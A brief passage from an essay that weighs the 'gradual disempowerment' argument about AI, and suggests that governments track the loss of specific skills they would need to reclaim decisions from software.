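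Proponents of the gradual disempowerment argument can answer that nobody can observe a permanent loss until it is too late to prevent. That is a good reason to take precautions, but a reversible case still isn't evidence of an irreversible one. A government could watch for the loss of specific abilities it would need to take decisions back, such as when the last official who knows how to run a tender without the software retires.
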